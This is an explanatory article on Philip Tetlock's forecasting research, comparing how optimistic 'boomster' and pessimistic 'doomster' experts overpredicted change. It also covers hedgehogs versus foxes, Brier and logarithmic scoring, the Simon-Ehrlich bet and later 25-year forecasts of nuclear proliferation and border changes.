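# Tetlock's boomsters and doomsters: do optimistic and pessimistic experts both overpredict change?

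## Who were the boomsters and doomsters, and how were they scored?

"Boomster" and "doomster" are informal names for people with opposed views of growth and natural resources. Doomsters expect resource or environmental limits to bring serious decline, while boomsters expect growth and human ingenuity to overcome those limits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used the pair as one way of sorting the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which describes his two-decade effort to collect forecasts from political and economic experts and check them against events. He could then compare the two camps' accuracy and test whether both overpredicted change, meaning that they gave departures from the status quo, for better or worse, a higher probability than the frequency of such departures warranted.

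### The dispute behind the labels

The pessimistic view reached a wide public around 1970. The biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to study what happens when population and industry grow exponentially but resources are finite. The economist Julian Simon replied that scarcity tends to correct itself, because a shortage raises a material's price, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less, recycle it or invent a substitute.

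In 1980 Simon and Ehrlich bet $200 on each of five metals that Ehrlich picked (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten). Simon would pay Ehrlich for any rise in the basket's inflation-adjusted price over the next ten years, and Ehrlich would pay Simon for any fall (Hannah Ritchie, *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades*, Our World in Data, 2025). All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid $576. Reporting the result in *The New York Times Magazine*, the journalist John Tierney described the bet as "the doomster against the boomster" (quoted in Cooperative Individualism's *Boomsters 1, Doomsters 0*). He also used the names Malthusians and Cornucopians in the article, whose opening appears in Afflictor's *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis*.

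The bet was a poor test of either theory. Ritchie reran it for the other decades since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. Nickel and chromium had fallen only slightly by 1990, and both would have counted for Ehrlich had the bet ended a year earlier. Both men were making claims about the long run. Over more than a century, the five prices fluctuated around a fairly level trend, even though the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. Ritchie takes this as support for Simon, who had said that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run.

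Another weakness of the bet as a test of judgment was that nobody stated a probability. Ehrlich would have owed the same $576 whether he had been 55% or 99% sure that prices would rise. To tell a cautious forecaster from a confident one, researchers have to ask for probabilities, from many people and about many events.

### The study

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that he started in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. He recruited 284 people who "made their living commenting or offering advice on political and economic ...", according to the Journal of Accountancy. Dan Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the anonymous volunteers included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The typical participant had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience, according to Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock’s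 Expert Political Judgment*.

Anonymous experts have less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to work hard on their answers. Collins suspects that many of the judgments were made without much thought.

Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives the usual figure for the size of the study, 82,361 forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately. Most questions offered three possible outcomes and the expert gave a probability for each, so 82,361 probabilities would come from roughly 27,500 questions.

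In a *New Yorker* review quoted in the blog post *Experts make bad predictions* (2006), Louis Menand described the three possible outcomes as the status quo continuing, more of something (such as political freedom or economic growth), or less of it. Collins's examples are whether a government will keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether GDP growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a probability of 70%.

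Experts made forecasts both inside and outside their specialties, mostly for one, three or five years ahead. In a few small side exercises, they also made forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, and in some cases 50 and 100, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues that returns to the old data.

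In the GDP example, the status quo is a band of growth rates, so an economist who believes that 3% growth can go on indefinitely is a boomster who predicts no change. Boomsters overpredict change in the optimistic direction here only if they put too much weight on the top band, where growth is faster than usual.

Tetlock also chose the questions with some care, but his method has drawn criticism. The book's methodological appendix has a rule against bothering experts too often with "dumb questions". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argues that this removed the questions on which a field has reached a solid consensus, so the study shows overconfidence only about controversial matters. Collins adds that the answer options were narrow, so nobody could lose points by predicting a million per cent growth, which raises a random guesser's score. Both objections mainly affect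 the comparison between experts and chance. They matter less for the comparison between boomsters and doomsters, who faced the same sort of question, but they do mean that the frequency of change in Tetlock's sample is not the frequency in the world at large.

### How the scoring worked

A **base rate** is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable cases. In an example from Tetlock and Karvetski's paper, experts in 1988 and 1997 judged 42 cases in which a country (or, in one case, a terrorist group) might become a declared nuclear power. This happened within 25 years in five of the 42 cases, so the base rate was 5/42, or 12%. The rate depends on which cases are included. Tetlock and colleagues included only plausible candidates, and they note that adding countries like Iceland and Fiji would have lowered it.

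**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events they describe. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his experts were 90% confident, the event happened about 70% of the time, a calibration error of about 20 percentage points.

**Discrimination** is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who gives an average of 70% to the events that occur and 20% to those that don't is discriminating, while one who gives 40% to both groups is not. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating. Someone who answered "12%" to all 42 nuclear questions would be perfectly calibrated, but their answers wouldn't show which countries to watch.

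The **Brier score** puts both skills into one number. For a single yes-or-no event it is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores .01 if the event happens and .81 if it does not, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores .25 every time. Averaged over many forecasts, the score splits into three parts:

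Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Resolution is the part of the score that measures discrimination. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and forecasters can't change it. On the 42 nuclear questions it is about .105, which is also the total score of someone who says 12% every time. Someone who instead gave every country a 40% chance would add a calibration error of (.40 − .12)², or about .08, and score about .18. The extra .08 comes entirely from overpredicting change.

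When a question has three outcomes, one can treat each as a separate yes-or-no event and average the three squared gaps. The table shows this calculation for the GDP question, with four invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Below 1.75% | 1.75% to 3.25% | Above 3.25% | Score if growth stays in the middle band | Score if growth is above 3.25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold boomster | 10% | 20% | 70% | .38 | .05 |
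| Bold doomster | 70% | 20% | 10% | .38 | .45 |
| Cautious forecaster | 20% | 60% | 20% | .08 | .35 |
| Equal split | 33% | 33% | 33% | .22 | .22 |

The boomster and the doomster make opposite forecasts about the economy, but when nothing unusual happens they get the same bad score, worse than if they had given every outcome equal probability. The boomster scores very well when a boom arrives. Whether that makes up for the other years depends on the base rate of booms.

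### The simple rules that experts had to beat

A Brier score of .18 means little by itself because some questions are harder than others. Tetlock therefore compared the experts with mechanical rules that anyone could apply to the same questions. The crudest rule, which matters less here than two others, is the equal split in the table's last row. Most newspaper accounts call it the "dart-throwing chimpanzee."

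The no-change baseline predicts that things will stay as they are, so on a yes-or-no question about change, it always puts the probability of change at zero. On the 42 nuclear questions, it would be wrong five times, for a Brier score of 5/42, or .12. That is better than the score of the forecaster who gave every country 40%, even though the baseline has no discrimination and would miss every new nuclear power.

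The trend baseline predicts that the recent rate of change will continue. Suppose a country's defense budget has been growing by 4% a year. The no-change rule predicts the same budget next year, and the trend rule predicts another 4% increase. The two rules usually give the same prediction for slow-moving things like borders, but not for anything that grows, and growth is what boomsters and doomsters argue about. A boomster who expects past growth to continue makes the same prediction as the trend rule, while a doomster who expects a collapse predicts something neither rule does.

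A third possible benchmark is to predict the base rate itself. Tetlock and colleagues use it in the later paper but warn that it has an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1988 knew how often things would change by 2013. Forecasters could have used the no-change or trend rule at the time, without hindsight.

### What the experts believed, and how they thought

Tetlock placed his experts on three spectra of opinion, which the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, names as "liberals versus conservatives, realists versus idealists, doomsters versus boomsters". The second spectrum comes from the study of international relations. Realists think that states pursue power and that the strong get their way, while idealists put more faith in shared rules, ideals and cooperation. Some accounts call the idealists institutionalists, because they expect international institutions to restrain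 states, and *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) likewise sets "neorealist" forecasters beside "neo-institutionalist" ones. The labels are close but not identical, since a person can trust institutions without being much of an idealist.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, uses the words "optimist" and "pessimist" for the third spectrum. These terms are convenient but a little too broad, because the doomster end is about resources and the environment. An expert who expected a nuclear war, or who was gloomy by temperament, would not be a doomster for that reason alone. LeCompte gives neither the survey questions behind the scale nor the number of experts at each end, so it is hard to say how extreme an "extreme" boomster in the study was.

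Tetlock separately measured whether his experts reasoned more like "hedgehogs" or "foxes". He borrowed the terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply one big theory everywhere, while foxes work with many partial ideas and hold them tentatively. Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however" and more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible, while foxes qualified their claims with "but" and "although" and were happy to say "maybe". The two groups overlapped, and Collins describes the measure as a continuum, so most people were presumably some mixture.

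The hedgehog–fox scale is easy to confuse with the boomster–doomster scale because Tetlock often uses boomsters and doomsters as examples of hedgehogs. In *Superforecasting* (2015), in a passage that Life Itself reproduces, he and Gardner describe hedgehogs who thought the world was running out of everything and others who thought there was a substitute for everything, along with socialist and free-market hedgehogs. They agreed on almost nothing, but they all squeezed every problem into a favorite theory and treated whatever didn't fit as a distraction.

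The opinion scales measure what an expert believes, and the fox–hedgehog scale measures how the expert uses those beliefs to answer a question. Two boomsters, equally sure that ingenuity will eventually beat scarcity, might be asked whether a certain country will grow by more than 3.25% next year. The hedgehog reasons straight from the principle and says 80%. The fox holds the same principle but also considers the country's debts, its coming election and how rarely it has grown that fast before, and says 30%. They are at the same point on the boomster–doomster scale but would get very different Brier scores.

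The two measures could still be correlated, since people with one big theory may well tend toward the ends of an opinion scale and foxes toward the middle. But the overlap was not complete. LeCompte reports separate results for foxes and hedgehogs among the experts with extreme opinions, so there must have been enough of each to compare.

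## Did both camps overpredict change, and why?

Extreme optimists overestimated the probability of change for the better, and extreme pessimists overestimated the probability of change for the worse, according to LeCompte. Tetlock's forecasters as a group also gave change too much probability and the status quo too little. This error was larger for experts in their own fields than for "dilettantes", professionals forecasting outside their specialty. Hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes, who were more likely to predict modest change or none.

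These findings are about groups. Suppose 20 boomsters gave faster growth an average probability of 40%, and it happened in 25% of cases. As a group, they overpredicted it by 15 percentage points, but one of them may have said 25% every time.

LeCompte gives no figure for the size of the error in either camp, so we can't tell from his account whether boomsters or doomsters were worse. He mentions the two camps to explain why hedgehogs scored badly, so the finding may be mostly about hedgehogs with extreme views. Foxes with equally extreme views may have made the error less or not at all.

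### Thinking style mattered more than outlook

Moderates forecast "somewhat better" than extremists on all three of Tetlock's opinion scales, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an account of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias. Of the three, only the boomster–doomster scale had a statistically significant link with accuracy, and the link was weak. Education, years of experience and access to classified information had no significant link either. The fox–hedgehog scale had the strongest one, significant at the 1% level. (If thinking style had no real connection with accuracy, a link that strong would turn up by chance less than 1% of the time.)

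It is unclear whether the weak link favored boomsters or doomsters. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock reported that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists. He may have left out a minor result, or the link could be due to chance. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* names eight traits besides thinking style, and even if none of them mattered, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test.

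The success of moderates doesn't explain the link between accuracy and where experts fall on the boomster-doomster scale. An ordinary correlation measures whether accuracy rises or falls from one end of a scale to the other, so it would be close to zero if boomsters and doomsters did equally badly and moderates did well.

LeCompte reports that extreme views helped foxes slightly but hurt hedgehogs considerably. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* likewise reports that extremists did far worse than moderates among hedgehogs, with little difference among foxes.

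The same account gives scores for both groups and for several mechanical rules. Higher is better on this measure, unlike the Brier score.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | .070 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case | .035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation from each case | .025 |
| Foxes | .015 |
| All experts | .000 |
| Base rate for the whole period, future included | .000 |
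| Equal split ("chimp") | −.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −.025 |
| Base rate from the recent past, restrictive version | −.025 |
| Base rate from the recent past, expansive version | −.045 |

The extrapolation rules project each case's own past forward, much as the trend baseline does. The models in the top row are a more elaborate version of these rules. They use past data to estimate how a variable depends on its own earlier values and on other variables. On average, these models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters explained about 20% and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%.

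Predicting from recent base rates did worse than splitting probability equally among the possible outcomes. Experts could not have fixed their forecasts just by looking up how often things had recently changed, because the next few years might be calmer or more turbulent. Even the base rate for the whole forecast period, which nobody could have known in advance, only tied with the average expert. Experts must have known something useful about individual cases to match it despite overpredicting change.

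### How a story displaces a base rate

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock described two experts on Saudi Arabia. One talks about a fundamentalist coup. The other mentions sources of instability but also "really powerful equilibrium forces", and concludes that the status quo will probably continue. Tetlock thinks an audience would obviously pick the first expert.

It is easier to tell a story about a coup than about nothing happening, because a coup has causes and a sequence of events, such as a quarrel over the succession that splits the army. A forecaster thinking through that story can easily leave out the base rate, which is not part of it. An example of a base rate is the number of coups per decade in similar monarchies.

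Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, because every part of it has to come true. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a succession quarrel, a 40% chance that a quarrel would split the army, and a 30% chance that a split would end in a coup. The chance of a coup by this route is .3 × .4 × .3, or less than 4%. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock give the example of a dam collapse in California that causes mass drowning. Forecasters may rate this as more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, which is logically impossible.

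Collins describes an experiment that Tetlock ran around the time of Quebec's independence referendum. When Tetlock asked only whether Canada would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the question into many detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. When the experts then had to bring their totals back down to 1, the foxes did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

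LeCompte adds that imagining a scenario raised its judged probability more when it involved change than when it kept the status quo. The effect was stronger for experts than for dilettantes, which fits the general finding that experts overpredicted change more.

This explanation fits the difference between foxes and hedgehogs less well, since Tetlock's scenario exercise inflated foxes' probabilities more, yet hedgehogs overpredicted change more in the main study. Foxes may have taken seriously whatever scenarios Tetlock gave them. Hedgehogs rejected scenarios that clashed with their theory, but in their ordinary forecasts they may already have put too much weight on the one story their theory supplied.

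Experts also tended to calculate probabilities as if their own theory were certainly true. Collins reports that few of them spontaneously allowed for the chance that it was wrong. A boomster who did so would calculate:

P(boom) = P(boom if the theory is right) × P(theory is right) + P(boom if it is wrong) × P(theory is wrong)

Suppose a boomster is 60% sure of a theory that implies an 80% chance of a boom, and the chance is 25% if the theory is wrong. The boomster should then put the chance of a boom at .8 × .6 + .25 × .4, or 58%. A boomster who ignores the possibility that the theory is wrong will say 80%. A doomster who makes the same mistake with a theory of collapse, and has the same numbers, will also overstate the chance of collapse by 22 points.

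Hedgehogs were also slow to learn from such mistakes. After a failed forecast, they revised their beliefs by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence) required, compared with 59% for foxes. If a failed prediction of a boom should have cut confidence in a theory from 60% to 40%, the typical hedgehog would still be about 56% confident and the typical fox about 48%. After a successful forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required revision and foxes 60%, so a hedgehog with a mixed record could become increasingly confident.

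Knowing more about a subject did not always improve forecasts. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that foxes forecast better inside their specialties than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. A hedgehog who knows more about a country may just find more evidence for the same explanation.

The question format may be a simpler explanation for some of the overprediction. A typical question had three possible answers, two of which were changes, so an expert who had no idea and split the probability evenly would give change a 67% chance. If change happens half the time, that is 17 points too high, even if the expert had no story about why change would happen. This could explain some of the error among cautious forecasters, but it is a poor explanation for hedgehogs, who favored extreme probabilities.

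### Averaging a boomster and a doomster

An invented example shows which of these errors cancel out when forecasters disagree. Suppose that over many similar questions, the status quo continues 50% of the time, things get better 25% of the time and worse 25%. The error in the table below is the sum of the squared differences between a forecast's three probabilities and these frequencies.

| Forecast | Status quo | Better | Worse | Squared error |
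| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boomster | 20% | 65% | 15% | .26 |
| Doomster | 20% | 15% | 65% | .26 |
| Average of the two | 20% | 40% | 40% | .135 |
| Equal split | 33% | 33% | 33% | .04 |
| Certain of no change | 100% | 0% | 0% | .375 |

The boomster's error is .09 for the status quo, .16 for "better" and .01 for "worse". The doomster's errors are the same, but with those for "better" and "worse" swapped. Averaging the two forecasts cuts the combined error on "better" and "worse" from .17 to .045, because each forecaster's underestimate offsets part of the other's overestimate. The error on the status quo stays at .09 because both forecasters gave it 20%.

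That shared error is now two-thirds of the total, which is why the average is still less accurate than an equal split. Being certain that nothing will change is even worse in this example, because change happens half the time.

For squared errors, there is an exact rule for how much averaging helps:

error of the average forecast = average error of the individuals − their average squared distance from the average forecast

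Here the difference is .26 − .125 = .135. People gain more from averaging when they disagree more, and they gain nothing if they all make the same mistake.

Tetlock's data fit this pattern. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat only about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate. Averaging could hardly have helped the hedgehogs so much if they had all erred in the same direction, so a large part of their extra error relative to foxes must have come from errors in opposite directions.

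Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, turn this into a rule of thumb: consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and average the six forecasts. The spread of the forecasts gives a rough measure of the risk. Tschoegl had worked in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for fund managers in the UK, Europe and elsewhere, who did something similar. They wanted a range of possibilities as well as a best guess, and a hedgehog who moved toward the consensus was less useful to them.

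The averaging rule requires at least one hedgehog from each camp, because the average of ten boomsters' forecasts is still optimistic. But if all the advisers underestimate the chance that the status quo will continue, their average will underestimate it too.

### The hedgehogs' defenses

Experts who had forecast badly gave many reasons why their errors should not count against them, including that they had made "the right mistake". In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock summarizes this as the view that overestimating is better than underestimating. A doomster might say that a false alarm about famine does less harm than an unexpected famine, while a boomster might say that investors lose more by missing a boom than by waiting for one that never comes.

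Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, but according to Collins the hedgehogs still did not catch up. The defense also mixes up how likely an event is with how bad it would be. If a famine would do 100 units of damage and a grain reserve that prevents it costs 5 units, the reserve is worth buying at any probability above 5%. A doomster who thinks the chance is 10% can argue for the reserve without claiming it is 40%.

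Hedgehogs could also point to their successes. In his Long Now talk, Tetlock credited them with some of the most far-fetched forecasts that came true, including civil war in Yugoslavia and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. They had also predicted a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, neither of which had happened by 2007. Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound that whether such hits are worth the false alarms is a value judgment. Someone who wants a list of possible disasters may think they are. But the hits don't show that hedgehogs were accurate overall. LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus for correct extreme forecasts made up for the wrong ones.

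The near-miss defense is that the predicted event almost happened. An expert who had forecast a return to hard-line Soviet rule could point to the coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days. Some near misses are real evidence, since one failure doesn't refute a 70% forecast. But giving partial credit for near misses closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes only when Tetlock made the credit implausibly large. Collins also notes that almost none of the experts suggested making the same allowance for other people's failed predictions.

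Other experts said that the questions covered too short a period. This objection matters a great deal for boomsters and doomsters, whose main claims are about the long run. Collins replies that the hedgehogs had such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right about any long-term trend. That is true, but one camp could still be right. A better reply is that being right about the long run does not excuse a wrong short-run probability. Someone who correctly expects a mineral to run out in 2050 should still give a low probability to its running out in five years. Hedgehogs' longer-range forecasts in the main study were also especially weak, although few of those looked further ahead than five years.

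The economist John Cochrane offered another defense of hedgehogs. He suggested that they are good at conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy. Many boomster claims have this form, such as the claim that people will find substitutes if prices are free to rise. Gardner and Tetlock agree that the idea deserves a test but doubt that it is right. They found no sign that experts predict policy changes any better or worse than the results of those changes, and they say that experts become less accurate as the combinations of events get more complex. A test would be hard to run, because a forecaster whose prediction fails can always say that the government did not really adopt the policy.

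The remaining objection, from Caplan, is that Tetlock left out the questions experts find easy. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), he adds that the only laypeople in any major comparison, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than both the experts and random guessing.

Leaving out the easy questions probably made the overprediction look larger. The answer to many easy questions is "no change", such as whether Switzerland will still be a democracy next year. Experts would have correctly given change almost no probability on these questions, so including them would have reduced the experts' average error.

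The comparison between hedgehogs and foxes holds up better. LeCompte reports that adjusting for difficulty helped both groups but did not let the hedgehogs catch up. In *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan does not defend experts' confidence on controversial questions, and the future of growth and resources is one of them. Collins says experts should have to beat simple extrapolation instead of random guessing, and even the foxes did not beat extrapolation.

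## Do experts also overpredict change over 25 years?

Few of the forecasts in Tetlock's main study looked more than five years ahead, and longer track records are rare. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to check and that forecasters seldom stated their confidence as a number. Tetlock's small side exercises avoided both problems, and in 2024 he and his colleagues published scores for the forecasts whose deadlines had passed.

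The results were mixed. On average, forecasters gave the spread of nuclear weapons too much probability and changes to national borders slightly too little.

### The forecasts and the errors

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, in which a region would break away or the boundary between two states would move. Four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group specialized in border conflicts. On each topic, the rest were well-educated generalists.

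The table shows how often change happened, and how far the average forecast was above (+) or below (−) that rate, in percentage points.

| Topic and horizon | Rate of change | All forecasters | Specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | +6 | +4 | +6 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | −3 | −4 | −3 |
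| Borders, 10 years | 13% | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | −3 | −4 | −3 |

Tetlock and colleagues describe the underestimate of border changes as statistically significant only at five years. But their 95% confidence interval for all forecasters at 25 years is −5 to −1 points, which also excludes zero, so the evidence for an underestimate then is a little stronger than they suggest.

The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the risks they study, since alarming forecasts make a specialty look important. But specialists overestimated proliferation less than nonspecialists did, and their forecasts of border changes were, if anything, slightly lower than nonspecialists' forecasts. In the 2005 results, by contrast, experts overpredicted change more in their own fields than outside them.

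All these errors are small, and a single event could have reversed some of them. Tetlock and colleagues' reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), lists the average 25-year forecast for each country. The specialists' averages add up to 3.8 new declared nuclear powers and the generalists' to 4.0. The actual number was three (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The largest false alarms were Iran, to which specialists gave a 52% chance, and Iraq, to which they gave 37%. If Iran had declared itself a nuclear power in time to count in both sets of forecasts, the 25-year rate would have been 17% instead of 12%, and the overestimate would have almost disappeared.

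The border result depends just as much on a few cases. The forecasters in effect expected about eight changes in 25 years, and there were nine, three of which involved Ethiopia. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored one of those three, the Ethiopia–Eritrea border, as no change. This hardly affected the Brier scores, but it would remove nearly all of the underestimate at both 5 and 25 years. The confidence intervals probably don't reflect this sensitivity, because they seem to measure how much the forecasters differed from one another, and all the forecasters were scored against the same events.

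### Why there is no general rule here

Experts gave the two kinds of change similar odds over 25 years, roughly 18% for proliferation and 20% for borders. One turned out to be rarer than predicted and the other more common, so experts overpredicted change on only one of the two topics. People who are unsure of a base rate can easily make both errors without being especially drawn to stories about change.

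The question format may also explain some of the contrast with the main study. Two of the three possible answers in the main study were kinds of change, which may have pushed undecided experts toward predicting change. The long-range questions asked for the probability of one specific change, so their format would not have pushed experts that way.

Long horizons bring in another error, which works against overprediction. If the chance of an event in each period is f, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

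1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance in every five-year period compounds to a 41% chance over 25 years. Most forecasters who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this compounding implies. Someone who is too alarmed about the next five years can therefore be about right, or even too complacent, about the next 25.

The answer scale makes small biases hard to measure. Forecasters could choose only 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round estimates closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all judgments. If the estimates behind those zeros averaged 2%, rounding them down lowered the average forecast by 1.3 points, which is a large part of a three-point underestimate. Rounding estimates of 6% to 9% up to 10% would have offset some of this.

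### Overpredicting change and still forecasting well

Overestimating proliferation reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding six percentage points to every otherwise calibrated forecast would worsen the Brier score by .06², or less than .004. Over 25 years, forecasters scored .07 on proliferation, against .12 for the no-change baseline, and .15 on borders, against .23. The baseline did slightly better only on five-year proliferation questions, scoring .02 against .03.

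Forecasters beat the baseline because they gave much higher probabilities to changes that happened than to changes that didn't. Over 25 years, proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country went nuclear and 9% to the others, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no such advantage on borders. They gave an average of 37% to the changes that happened, compared with 41% for generalists, and both groups gave 14% to those that didn't.

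The political scientist Paul Poast suggests a reason in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*. People who follow the subject only in the news underestimate how technically difficult it is to build a bomb, while border disputes require less technical knowledge. If Poast is right, people sometimes overpredict change because they don't know the obstacles to it, and they should do so less as they learn more about the subject.

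These scores probably overstate the forecasters' skill, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of doing well. They used only slow-moving topics, with a rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years. If they applied that limit to the actual outcomes, they also excluded any topic on which change was surprisingly common, which would bias the sample toward overprediction.

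### Pessimists about nuclear war

Tetlock and colleagues did not use the boomster–doomster scale in this exercise. The closest they came to measuring pessimism was asking the 1997 group to rate nuclear deterrence from 1 ("extremely fragile") to 9 ("extremely robust"). That rating measures pessimism about war rather than resources.

Forecasters who thought deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The correlation was .55 for the next 10 years, .68 for 25, .72 for 50 and .77 for 100. (The published figures are negative because high answers meant deterrence was "robust".) But views on deterrence had zero correlation with forecasts of proliferation.

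Experts who saw deterrence as more fragile were also less accurate about nuclear war over the first 10 and 25 years, with a correlation of .51 between that view and worse scores. With only 34 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .7. More seriously, all these scores depend on one fact, that nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022. When an event doesn't happen, the Brier score is the square of the forecast probability, so whoever gave the lowest probability gets the best score. The correlation with accuracy therefore mostly repeats the finding that pessimists gave higher probabilities.

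The absence of a war is weak evidence about which group judged the risk better. Proliferation specialists put the 25-year risk at 11% on average and the other forecasters put it at 18%, so the specialists gave peace an 89% chance and the others gave it 82%. By Bayes' theorem, someone who initially thought the two estimates were equally likely to be right should now give the specialists' estimate only a 52% chance of being the right one.

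### Scoring forecasts of rare catastrophes

Tetlock and colleagues warn that forecasters who give a catastrophe low odds will look good until it happens, and then look worse than everyone who took the risk more seriously. To see how much worse, they rescored the forecasts as if there had been a nuclear war, using both the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

The **logarithmic score** is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where f is the forecast probability. As with the Brier score, lower is better. The two differ most when a forecaster has nearly ruled out something that then happens. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (.98 and .998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite logarithmic score.

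The table gives average scores for the 10- and 25-year forecasts of nuclear war.

| History | Brier, specialists | Brier, others | Log, specialists | Log, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No nuclear war by 2022 (actual) | .01 | .06 | .09 | .21 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | .40 | .37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | .85 | .73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

The specialists go from better to worse under both scoring rules. An early war would cancel the lead they had built up over two or three peaceful periods like this one by the Brier score, and over about five by the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty would be larger if Tetlock and colleagues had not replaced every forecast of zero with 1% to avoid infinite scores.

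They recommend logarithmic scoring when the aim is to discourage people from missing catastrophes. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true risk. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who calls an earthquake impossible will usually score better than one who says 3 in 1,000. Stephen Jewson, who worked for a catastrophe-modeling firm, argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that this is reason enough to abandon the Brier score. Serafini and colleagues think the choice should depend on the use, and that the logarithmic score is perhaps better for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

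Logarithmic scoring doesn't reward exaggerating a risk, however. Suppose again that the true risk is 1 in 1,000, and that one forecaster says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in 100. Both are wrong by a factor of ten. The second forecaster's expected penalty, beyond what someone who gave the true risk would get, is 100 times the first's under the Brier score and about five times the first's under the logarithmic score.

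A different formula can't supply the missing evidence either. In the actual history, the logarithmic score also favors the specialists, .09 to .21. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) discuss this problem in *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to Nassim Taleb and his coauthors, who had attacked the use of forecasting tournaments to judge extreme risks. Tournament organizers had picked questions whose answers they thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that methods that improve forecasts in that range may do little for much rarer events, and they describe the skeptics' worry that it could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated. They reply that governments can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, so they have to judge which are more likely, whether or not they use numbers.

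Waiting for a catastrophe and then praising those who predicted it would be no better. Lerch and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people check forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. A fair comparison also has to count the false alarms in quiet years.

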